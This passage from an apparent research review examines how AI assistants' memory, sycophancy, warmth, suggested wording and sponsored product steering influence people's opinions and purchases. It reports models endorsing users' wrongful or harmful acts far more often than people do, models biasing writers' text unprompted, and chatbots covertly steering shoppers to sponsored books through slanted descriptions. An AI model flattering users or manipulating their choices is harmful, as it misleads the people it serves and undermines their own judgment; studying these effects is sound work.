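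| Include the assistant's replies when extracting notes (Bensal and colleagues) | Fell from 41.0% to 20.3% | Rose from 73.6% to 75.2% |
| Store a summary of the conversation instead of notes (Bensal and colleagues) | Fell from 41.0% to 12.8% | Rose from 73.6% to 75.7% |
| Insert only notes that closely resemble the question (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Leakage fell from 50% to 0%, sycophancy from 88% to 14% | Failures to use a helpful note rose from 20% to 97% |
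| Have a second model choose the notes (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Leakage fell from 50% to 31%; sycophancy hardly changed | Failures to use a helpful note rose from 19% to 27% |
| Tell the model to use memory only when appropriate (Xiang and colleagues) | Accuracy when memory conflicted with evidence rose by 31.6 points with the full conversation and 9.8 with A-Mem | Accuracy on personalised tasks fell by 13 to 21 points |

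Bensal and colleagues don't recommend replacing notes with summaries, even though summaries have the best results in the table. Their version could not update old summaries, so contradictions would build up over time. Including the assistant's replies also caused the system to record the assistant's corrections as the user's beliefs. The recall test measures whether a model can retrieve facts from long conversations, which is only part of useful personalisation.

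The trade-off is clearest with strict filtering. At the strictest setting, it stopped all leakage, but the model missed a helpful note in nearly every case where it needed one. Pulipaka and colleagues got a better balance by automatically optimising a prompt using examples of failures. The resulting instructions were to sort notes by relevance and never treat a user's opinions as fact. Asking a model to check itself can make it perform worse. When Xiang and colleagues added the question "Are you sure?", average performance fell by 10 to 28 points.

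Feng and colleagues had the model work out what the user probably meant before deciding whether to use a preference. They report that, among cases with several preferences, the share with every preference handled correctly rose from 6.7% to 24.0%, a relative improvement of 258%. The model still mishandled at least one preference in about three-quarters of these cases. The method only slightly increased the number of relevant preferences that the model ignored.

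A user can also correct a memory, but the timing matters. In MIST, most of the effect disappeared when users admitted their mistakes before the system extracted its notes. Mao and colleagues had users take a claim back after the agent had saved it. On one platform, this lowered failures on related questions only from 36.3% to 33.6%, while asking the agent to correct or delete the note lowered them to 30.3%. A strong instruction not to save the claim lowered overall failures from 35.3% to 29.3%, about the same as in runs where the agent had saved nothing. The researchers did not measure how much this reduced useful personalisation.

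### Whether people want the changed answers

Most of these tests use a model or an answer key to judge whether memory made a reply worse. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead had 87 people compare replies to their own past questions, written with and without their stored memories. When the model had ordinary instructions to use memory where appropriate, people preferred the reply with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without it in 41.9%, and rated the two about the same in the rest. When the model was told to personalise as much as possible, those figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers had chosen pairs in which memory substantially changed the reply, so the results don't describe everyday replies, many of which memory would barely alter.

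Automatic judges chose the replies with memory substantially more often than the participants did. A developer who relied on these judges could therefore personalise more than users want.

People may also prefer a reply without acting on it. Neither these participants nor the students in the study by Jain and colleagues had to make a decision using the replies, and the benchmarks involved no users making choices. The evidence shows that a saved note can move the thriller to the top of the list, but not that the woman would then buy it instead of the saga. Testing that requires comparing people's real choices with and without the assistant's memory, as in a trial that followed users for five days.

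## Experiments on tailoring messages to the individual

To isolate how much knowing a person adds to a system's influence, a researcher needs at least two messages from the same system, one written with facts about the recipient and one without. Suppose a model writes three kinds of blurb for the thriller: one based on the reader's own profile, one for readers in general and one based on a stranger's profile. If 40% of readers buy after seeing their own blurb, 36% after the general one and 28% after the stranger's, tailoring adds 4 percentage points. Comparing only the reader's own blurb with the stranger's would give a difference of 12 points, 8 of which come from the stranger's blurb putting people off.

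The blurb written for a stranger is still useful as a check. If it sold as many books as the one written for the reader, the facts about her would be irrelevant, and any advantage over the general blurb would have to come from something else, such as a livelier style. The general blurb also has to be on the same subject and as good as the model can make it. Many comparisons don't meet these conditions. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, mention an experiment in which personalised chatbot conversations raised more for charity than non-personalised ones on an unrelated topic. Talking about charity, with or without personalisation, could have produced that difference.

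### Two results that suggested a large effect

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments, with 1,788 people in all, in which early OpenAI models wrote ads and political appeals for people with particular traits or values. Most of the experiments compared messages written for different kinds of people. For example, participants saw an iPhone ad written for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" beside one for someone "reserved and quiet", and the more extraverted they were, the more they preferred the first. Of the 33 effects tested, 20 were statistically significant. As Matz and colleagues acknowledge, these comparisons can't show whether matching a message to the reader makes it more persuasive or mismatching makes it less so.

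Only their last experiment included generic ads. The researchers already knew the personalities of its 297 participants, and ChatGPT wrote each person an ad based on their most extreme trait. When the ads were for a weekend in Rome, people who saw the personalised ad first rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who saw a generic ad first rated theirs, and said they would spend $117 more. When the researchers compared each person's answers to the two ads, the difference in what they said they would spend was $58. For Nike sneakers, the personalised ads had no significant advantage on either measure.

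In the best-known experiment, reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people each argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent's side were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with this information than when it was a person without it.

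That figure combines two differences, because the opponent was a machine and also had personal data. GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by an estimated 21.9% over the same human opponents. Dividing the two odds ratios (1.812 ÷ 1.219) gives 1.487, so the data itself raised the odds by about 48.7%. If 30% of people facing GPT-4 without the data reached a given level of agreement, about 39% would reach it when GPT-4 had the data.

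The 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the data may have added nothing or a great deal. The original paper called the gain significant, with a P value of 0.04. (A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as significant.) In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported a calculation error and changed the value to 0.07 (*Author Correction*, 2026). They now say this comparison alone can't establish an advantage for personalisation.

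Little other evidence was available at the time. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) included the seven experiments comparing models with human persuaders that met its criteria in a May 2025 search. The debate study was the only one in which a model had personal data.

### Stricter comparisons

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) compared three kinds of 200-word messages that GPT-4 wrote on four political issues. Some drew on up to nine of the reader's own attributes, such as age and party, some on incorrect attributes, and some on none. The table shows how many percentage points each kind moved support, compared with a control group.

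| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Generic | Tailored to the wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| China sanctions | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, the tailored messages did not differ significantly from the generic ones or from those written for the wrong kind of person. On China sanctions and NATO, they were significantly weaker than the generic ones. On digital privacy, tailoring appeared to add 1.65 points, but messages for the wrong kind of person did just as well, so the gain can't have come from knowing the reader. Each additional attribute added an estimated 0.13 points, which was not significant.

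Knowing more about a reader could make a model's message worse, because models are bad at ignoring what they are given, as the RPEval benchmark showed. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have reduced groups to stereotypes, which could put readers off. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, argues instead that personalisation only adds options, since a persuader can always ignore what it knows. It concludes that the useful question is which kind of personalisation helps most, and by how much.

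Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found no clear gain from tailoring in two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. A generic GPT-4 message, a tailored one and two kinds of six-turn conversation each moved opinions on immigration or schools by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more, so they could have missed a smaller one. Detecting a gain of 0.43 points would take about 22 times as many people as detecting one of 2 points, because the sample needed grows with the inverse square of the effect.

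Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had a sample on that scale. They randomly assigned 76,977 UK adults to conditions in three studies, which covered 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that was trying to change their mind, and rated it again. The researchers tried three ways of personalising:

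- They put the person's initial rating, and their written explanation of it, in the model's prompt.
- They trained models on persuasive conversations together with this information and nine facts about the person, such as age and party.
- They trained a second model, called a reward model, to use all the same information to pick the most persuasive of several candidate replies.

Together, these methods added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect (95% CI 0.22 to 0.64), and none added more than 1 point in any study. The average persuasive effect across conditions was 9.4 points, so personalisation accounted for about a twentieth of it, and several other changes had larger effects.

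| Change | Added persuasion |
|---|---|
| Personalisation, all methods | 0.43 pp |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 pp |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.29 pp |
| Picking replies with a reward model, for openly available models | 2.32 pp |
| A conversation instead of one 200-word message, for GPT-4o | 2.94 pp |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 pp |

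The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, and the researchers attribute the difference to post-training, the training that a developer gives a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. The reward model, another form of post-training, helped much less with models that developers had already trained heavily, adding 0.63 points on average.

Information density, meaning the number of checkable claims in a conversation, explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all the conditions. Each extra claim was associated with a rise of 0.30 points. On that estimate, using personal data had about the same effect as adding one and a half claims. The claims didn't have to be true. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

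### Donations of real money

Caffier and colleagues measured donations of real money, rather than ratings or opinions, in two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans. Each person read six short social media posts, one for each of six cancer charities, and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Two posts were tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, two were generic, and two were written for someone unlike the reader. For instance, a religious older man on the right might see an appeal written for a young left-wing woman with no religion. GPT-4.5 wrote one post of each kind, and people wrote the other three.

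In the first experiment, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones, but wrongly tailored posts raised less. Among people who gave anything, tailored posts' share of the donations was 3.8 percentage points larger than that of wrongly tailored ones. In the second experiment, people gave an average of 13.7% of the bonus to each tailored post, 11.1% to each generic post and 11.0% to each wrongly tailored one. The difference between tailored and generic posts was statistically significant, but it came to about a quarter of a cent per post.

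Both experiments used the same GPT-4.5 posts but different human-written ones. Students trained in behavioural science wrote the human posts for the first experiment. For the second, members of the public wrote them for people like themselves, competing for a $10 prize. Tailoring helped only in the second experiment, possibly because its human posts were better targeted, although the benefit of tailoring did not differ significantly between human and AI posts.

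The readers' ratings show a penalty for wrong tailoring more clearly than a gain from correct tailoring. In the second experiment, they rated GPT-4.5's tailored posts 4.93 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its generic posts 4.94 and its wrongly tailored posts 4.55. If the same holds for assistants, one that relies on mistaken or outdated notes about a user may be less persuasive than one with no notes.

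### Adapting to a person's heart rate and pupils

A system can also respond to information that the user never chose to give. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets each held four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions. In two of these, the model received measures of how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn. Participants learned about this only halfway through the session.

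Before they knew, participants rated the model's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not, a difference of 1.42 points (95% CI 0.66 to 2.17). Over the whole session, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the model's position when it had the signals (95% CI 0.06 to 1.07). Opinions moved at least one point towards that position in 25 of the 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of the 46 without them.

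These effects are large, but the experiment doesn't isolate the contribution of the data. When the researchers removed the signals, they also removed the instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. The model's replies also differed in form, with an average of 68% containing a question mark when it had the signals and 92% when it did not. A chatbot that asks less and asserts more might be more persuasive even without the signals. Wei and colleagues could have tested whether the data mattered by giving the model the same instructions with another person's signals.

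Once participants knew about the sensing, its effect on their ratings shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer significant. But the informed conversations always came last, so fatigue or familiarity might explain the change. The shift in opinions did not clearly shrink. In other research, telling people about tailoring has made little difference. Matz and colleagues found about the same personality effects when people knew that an AI had written the ads for different personalities. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of political ads tailored to personality.

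### Why the results differ

Researchers have argued most about the data used to tailor messages. In a published letter, Teeny and Matz objected that Hackenburg and Margetts had used simple demographic facts when rich psychological data might have worked, and that GPT-4 had barely tailored its messages. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that the tailoring was slight and that other methods might do better. But they argued that attributes such as party, race and age strongly shape political opinions, and that campaigns can obtain them, unlike personality scores.

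The kind of personal data used can't fully explain why the results differ. Matz and colleagues used the same personality scores for Rome and for sneakers and found a clear effect only for Rome. Salvi and colleagues used demographic facts much like those of Hackenburg and Margetts and got a much larger estimate. In the *Levers* experiments, the models had the person's own reasons for their view. Those seem more useful in an argument than a personality score, yet the gain was still below 1 point. None of these experiments compared psychological and demographic data directly, so richer profiles might still help with some choices.

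People can find a message more persuasive without changing their minds or spending more. In one of the experiments by Matz and colleagues, 320 people each rated one iPhone ad and one political speech. They rated messages that matched them as more effective, but the match made no significant difference to how much they would pay or donate. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, often cited as evidence that tailoring works, also measured how persuasive people found political ads, not whether their views changed. In the second of the donation experiments, however, tailoring raised donations without significantly raising ratings.

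Tailoring looks more effective when it is compared with a weak generic message. For their generic ad, Matz and colleagues asked ChatGPT only to "Write a short ad for a weekend getaway to Rome", and got stock phrases about an enchanting city and charming streets. It is the shortest of the four Rome ads printed in the paper, so the personalised ads may have done better partly because they had more content. When Hackenburg and Margetts used a harder test, comparing tailored messages with what they called the "best message", the advantage disappeared.

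The difference between a single message and a dialogue is harder to assess, because studies that used dialogues got different results. Salvi and colleagues and Wei and colleagues reported large estimates, but the *Levers* experiments found a small one. Dialogue may even hide some of the benefit of knowing a person. A model with no profile can still respond to what someone says, and conversations in the *Levers* experiments averaged seven turns, so a profile adds only what the model would not have learned by talking.

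Sample size probably explains much of the rest. The key comparison in the debate study involved about 300 people, and the physiological study had 24 participants in total. In experiments that small, only large estimates reach statistical significance, so the significant results tend to overstate the effect. For political opinions, and for profiles of the kind a survey can provide, the *Levers* estimate of less than half a point deserves the most weight. The evidence on consumer choices is thinner, and the clearest gain, for the trip to Rome, is in what people said they would spend.

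### What the models did not know about people

The fullest profile in these experiments contained an opinion rating, a short explanation and nine facts, all collected for the study. People tell assistants far more than that. Dash and colleagues found health details among ChatGPT's saved memories, and regular users may also mention their debts, marriages and regretted purchases. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, note that participants in survey experiments talk to an unfamiliar chatbot, while real assistants draw on past conversations and inferences about their users, which could make people trust them more.

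A survey profile might state that a woman is 45 and votes for a certain party, leaving the model to infer what would persuade her. Months of her conversations with an assistant might show which suggestions she followed and which arguments she rejected. They would also contain many more irrelevant details that the model could misuse, though a newer model might handle these better than those tested in these experiments, which all date from 2025 or earlier. The small gains from survey profiles therefore may not hold for an assistant's memory. Researchers have begun to compare the two in trials lasting several days.

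## Experiments on agreement, warmth and wording

The wording of a reply can affect a decision even when the assistant knows nothing about the user and every fact stays the same. Suppose the woman with the holiday novel flies out a day early, misses her sister's birthday dinner and asks an assistant whether she was wrong. The assistant could truthfully reply that she needed the rest and had given plenty of notice, but leave out that her sister had planned the dinner for a month. It could say this coolly, or with praise and a heart emoji. It could also draft her message, so that she sends "I'm sorry you felt let down" instead of the "I'm sorry I missed it" she would have written herself.

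In experiments, agreement and suggested wording have changed what people said they thought or would do. Warmth has not made assistants more influential.

### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do.

| What users described | Human replies that endorsed it | Models' replies that endorsed it |
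|---|---|---|
| Everyday situations on which they wanted advice (3,027 questions) | 39% | 48 points more, on average |
| Conflicts in which a Reddit forum had judged them to be in the wrong (2,000 posts) | 0% | 51% |
| Potentially harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature (6,560 statements) | Not compared | 47% |

The paper's headline finding is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Its chart for everyday advice shows each model's difference from the human rate of 39%, so these figures appear to be percentage points. If so, the models endorsed the user about 87% of the time, more than twice the human rate. If the figure were a relative increase, the models' rate would be about 58%.

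For everyday advice and harmful acts, the rates exclude replies that neither endorsed nor rejected the action. The median model took an explicit side on only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions. The 0% in the second row is a result of how the researchers chose the posts. Those posts came from the same forum that Jain and colleagues used to test how memory affects agreement.

The Decoder describes someone who hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors to such a park are meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

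Strangers on a forum may be harsher than the people someone would normally ask. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes a letter to *Science* from Shaoshuai Meng, who raised this kind of objection and noted that people flatter one another too. Cheng and colleagues replied that their findings held when they used paid online workers as the comparison. They agreed that no single human baseline is ideal, since people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a source of neutral opinion.

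### Advice about personal conflicts

The same paper reports three experiments on how agreement affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four dilemmas from the forum. They read a reply that either endorsed their actions or said they were in the wrong. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after agreement than after disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

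| Rating | Imagined conflict, with tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, with stated source also varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

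All of these differences are statistically significant. Willingness to repair covered apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. In the live chats, this willingness was about 10% lower after agreement, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was −0.75 to −0.22 points.

In the imagined conflicts, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Cheng and colleagues report that 75% of people apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an agreeing one. The agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This may explain part of the effect, but the researchers did not vary it separately.

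Changing the reply's tone from machine-like to friendly and informal, while keeping the content the same, made no significant difference to whether people felt they were in the right or wanted to make amends. When the researchers attributed the reply to an AI instead of a person, people trusted the source less and rated the advice lower, but the reply influenced them just as much.

### Agreement compared with disapproval or neutrality

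Some of this effect may arise because criticism makes people more apologetic, since the other group talked to a disapproving chatbot. According to the preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title, the researchers told one version of GPT-4o in the live chats to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The agreeing version endorsed users about as often as commercial assistants did, but the disapproving version did not resemble those assistants, so the experiment compares something like an ordinary assistant with a stern critic.

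Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, instead compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking a side. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the agreeable chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot.

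This result weakens the case that a single agreeable chat distorts people's judgment, but doesn't settle the matter. Cheng and colleagues say that people often took neutral replies as approval, so a neutral chatbot might reassure someone almost as much as an agreeable one. The two papers also measured different things. The woman who missed the dinner could come to feel more justified without blaming her sister any more than before. An experiment comparing agreeable, neutral and critical chatbots with no chatbot at all could show which ones change people's judgments, and in which direction.

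The effect on people's sense of being in the right was about half as large in real conflicts as in imagined ones, and the effect on their willingness to repair the relationship shrank even more. This could be because people hold firmer views about their own lives. But the experiments also differed in other ways. The imagined conflicts involved a single written reply and a person whom the forum had clearly judged to be at fault.

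In the live experiment, nobody had judged who was right in the participants' real conflicts. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous ones, including disputes over boundaries in a relationship, and the critical chatbot disapproved of the participant's behaviour whatever they described. Someone who had set a reasonable boundary might have been right not to apologise, in which case the critical chatbot gave the worse advice. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a chatbot's stance can steer people, but weaker evidence that agreement left them worse off.

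All three experiments also relied on what people said immediately afterwards. Someone who feels justified after a chat may still apologise to her sister later. The messages in the imagined conflicts are closer to real behaviour than ratings are, but they were addressed to fictional people.

### Why people prefer the agreeable assistant

People trusted the assistant more when it agreed with them. In the first and third experiments by Cheng and colleagues, they rated its competence 6% to 8% higher and its integrity 6% to 9% higher. They were also about 13% more likely to say they would return to it. In the preprint, participants called the agreeing chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one. In the experiment that varied the stated source, agreement had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was more objective.

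The style of the replies may help explain this. According to Stanford University (2026), the models rarely told users outright that they were right, and tended to use neutral, academic language. One user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. One model called this "unconventional" but said it seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that people valued an agreeable chatbot mainly for its support. In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either an agreeable or a neutral chatbot. The agreeable chatbot's ratings were 0.54 SD higher for emotional support and 0.73 SD higher for recognising people's strengths, but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives. In another, 500 people tried unlabelled agreeable, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% most wanted to keep talking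 to the agreeable one. Those people were more likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

Wanting support is reasonable. Someone who blames herself for a quarrel she didn't cause may need reassurance, and reassuring her would also be accurate. Meng warns in a letter that making assistants less sycophantic could make them seem less empathetic and harder to use. But the support may have a social downside. Compared with people who had used the neutral chatbot, 592 people who had one conversation with the agreeable one expected that making a friend, partner or relative understand them would take slightly more effort (0.18 SD). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (0.26 SD).

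The tone experiment suggests that a developer could remove most of the influence by keeping the warmth and dropping the automatic endorsement, because the influence came from the endorsement rather than the tone. But a warm tone alone didn't make people rate the replies higher or want to return, so it might not win back users who miss being agreed with. Training on users' ratings would then continue to favour agreement.

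### Warmth and references to the user's life

Warmth could matter more when people have no opinion of their own. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested this by giving 407 people in the UK a scenario about an invented city planning a flood barrier. Participants read that experts recommended setting aside money to cover the project's risks, decided whether to approve the budget, and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, before repeating the decision and the rating.

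The assistant used the same prepared arguments with everyone. For half the participants, it added greetings, praise and emojis. For half of those who got these additions and half of those who didn't, it referred to the person's work, studies or hobbies and drew analogies from them. A nurse, for example, might read about flood risk in terms of a hospital ward.

Yazan and colleagues measured three outcomes, which gave different results:

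| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Trust in the assistant | Neither warmth nor personal references made a significant difference |
| Persuasion, meaning loss of confidence in the experts | Warmth alone reduced it by about 7 points, and so did personal references alone; with both, it was about the same as with neither |
| Reliance, meaning a change of decision to match the assistant's argument | 54% to 60% of people who had approved the budget now rejected it, with no detectable difference between versions |

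The plain assistant was the most persuasive, though the evidence is fairly weak. The experiment could reliably detect standardised effects of 0.20 or more, but the estimated effects of warmth and personal references were about 0.15. Personal references also made the answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, neither feature had a significant effect on its own.

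Trust was a poor predictor of who would rely on the assistant. People who rated it as more competent were somewhat more likely to reject the budget, but the researchers asked about trust only after the decision, so the decision could have influenced the rating. People who said they knew more about AI considered the assistant less competent but relied on it more.

Yazan and colleagues suggest that users are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert, but their design can't show this, because everyone heard from the experts first and the assistant last, and no group heard the same arguments from a person. Opinions clearly shifted toward the assistant's position, since only 9.5% of people who had initially rejected the budget switched to approving it, but the same arguments might have been just as persuasive in a newspaper column.

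Holding the arguments constant also excluded one way warmth might matter. Earlier research that Yazan and colleagues cite found that training a model to sound warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic. A warm assistant could therefore influence people through the content of its answers, even if the emojis themselves have no effect.

### Writing assistants that suggest opinions

An assistant that completes people's sentences can influence their views without giving advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with a tool that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that these people were twice as likely as those who wrote without the tool to write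 a paragraph supporting the side it favoured. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that view.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by analysing 1,291 writing sessions and interviewing 19 writers as they watched replays of their own sessions. The tool suggested text whenever a writer paused, typically for two seconds. Writers often began judging the suggestion before they had worked out what they wanted to say, and then built on it. They felt in full control because they could always edit the result. Seeing a suggestion on a subject strongly predicted that the subject would appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers' own text could explain some of that link, since the tool based its suggestions on what they had already typed.

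*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments with 2,582 people in which Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues repeated the test on other topics. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 in favour of testing moved the opinions of people who received them by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, compared with people who wrote unaided. Another group read the tool's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less. That comparison comes close to holding the information constant and changing only how people encounter it.

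Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words. This fits the idea that reading a suggestion is enough to change someone's opinion, but these people chose not to use the suggestions, so they may already have differed from the control group.

The second experiment had a stronger design because the researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier. It covered the death penalty, votes for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking, this time with suggestions from GPT-4. Opinions again moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, but not in the control group. Most people who saw the slanted suggestions called the tool reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

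The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in their opinions. Williams-Ceci suggests that a warning might need to appear next to each biased suggestion, which the experiment did not test. The researchers don't know why writing has this effect. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find the tool's arguments easier to recall. They also did not test whether the change lasts.

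In all these experiments, the researchers deliberately biased the tool. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that ordinary models can introduce bias unprompted. It compared the opinions expressed in people's writing before and after a model edited it. One model shifted the expressed opinion on every topic tested, and made it more favourable on all of them except atheism. Across five models, the direction of the edits correlated moderately (0.41) with the opinions the models gave when asked directly, even when the models were instructed to preserve the writer's meaning. Asking a model for its views would therefore miss much of the bias in its editing. The study measured changes in the edited text, whereas the evidence that people's own opinions shift comes from the experiments with deliberately biased tools.

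## Experiments on purchases and on whether people notice promotion

Suppose a publisher pays an online bookshop to promote the thriller. The shop could put it at the top of the search results, as shops have long done, or tell its chatbot to persuade customers to choose it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, compared these methods in an experiment with 2,012 American e-book readers. Two of the three researchers also worked on the GPT-4 debate experiment, which measured how far people's opinions moved, but here they recorded which product people chose.

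### A bookshop with sponsored titles

Each participant chose one book to receive free from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles, priced between $2.99 and $10. A fifth of the books the software showed were marked as sponsored. It picked these at random from the search results, so on average they should have suited readers as well as the others did. If promotion had no effect, people would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

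Some participants used an ordinary search page that showed ten books at a time, while the others talked to a chatbot that searched the catalogue and showed five. The chatbot ran on one of five models, assigned at random: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235B. About 400 people used each of the following versions of the shop.

| Version | How it promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Said they noticed bias | Detection score |
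|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | Put them at the top of each results page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | Put them first in the chatbot's list, with the catalogue's own descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | Told the chatbot to steer people strongly towards them and not to mention sponsorship | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with disclosure | Told the chatbot to persuade, but warned people beforehand and labelled the books "Sponsored" | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
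| Hidden persuasion | Told the chatbot to persuade without raising suspicion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 4.4 percentage points higher with chat placement than with search, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −3.9 to 12.7, so the chat format might have had a modest effect or none. The two versions also differed in how many books people saw at once. People enjoyed the chat more, rating it 4.16 out of 5 compared with 3.85 for search, but they were no more confident that their book would suit them.

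Instructing the chatbot to persuade had a much larger effect. It raised the share of participants choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points over chat placement (95% CI 25.4 to 43.3), so it changed the choices of at least roughly a third of participants. The rate slightly more than doubled compared with chat placement. The paper's headline figure, a near tripling, compares the persuading chatbot with the search page, so it also includes the effect of changing the interface.

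The persuading chatbots wrote their own descriptions, whereas the chat placement version used the catalogue's. No group used a chatbot that wrote its own descriptions but had no product to promote. Adding such a group probably wouldn't have changed the main result much, because nothing except the sponsored book's first position would have led the chatbot to favour it. But it would have shown how much a chatbot steers people by accident, for instance by describing the first book at greater length than the rest.

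With ordinary persuasion, the rate ranged from 47.6% for GPT-5.2 to 67.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but with only about 80 people per model, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

The instructions were blunter than a shop would need. They told the model to "strongly nudge the user to select sponsored products" and, in the versions without disclosure, added that participants had agreed to be deceived. The 61.2% figure therefore shows what these models could do when an operator told them to promote products. It doesn't estimate how often shoppers are steered now.

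### What the chatbots wrote about the other books

The persuading chatbots described the books unevenly, much like the assistant in the holiday example. Salvi and colleagues defined 11 tactics and used three newer models to check every book description for each one, counting a tactic only when all three agreed. They compared how often each tactic appeared in descriptions of sponsored books and other books.

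The last column below comes from a regression across all three persuasion versions. It estimates how much more likely people were to choose a sponsored book if the chatbot went from treating all the books alike to using the tactic in every description where doing so would favour the sponsored one.

| Tactic | Difference in use under ordinary persuasion | Associated change in choosing a sponsored book (95% CI) |
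|---|---|---|
| Caveats and warnings | 55 pp more often for other books | +20.9 pp (10.9 to 31.0) |
| A flat, minimal description | 42 pp more often for other books | +18.9 pp (7.7 to 30.0) |
| Linking the book to the reader's stated tastes | 65 pp more often for sponsored books | +11.8 pp (3.8 to 19.8) |
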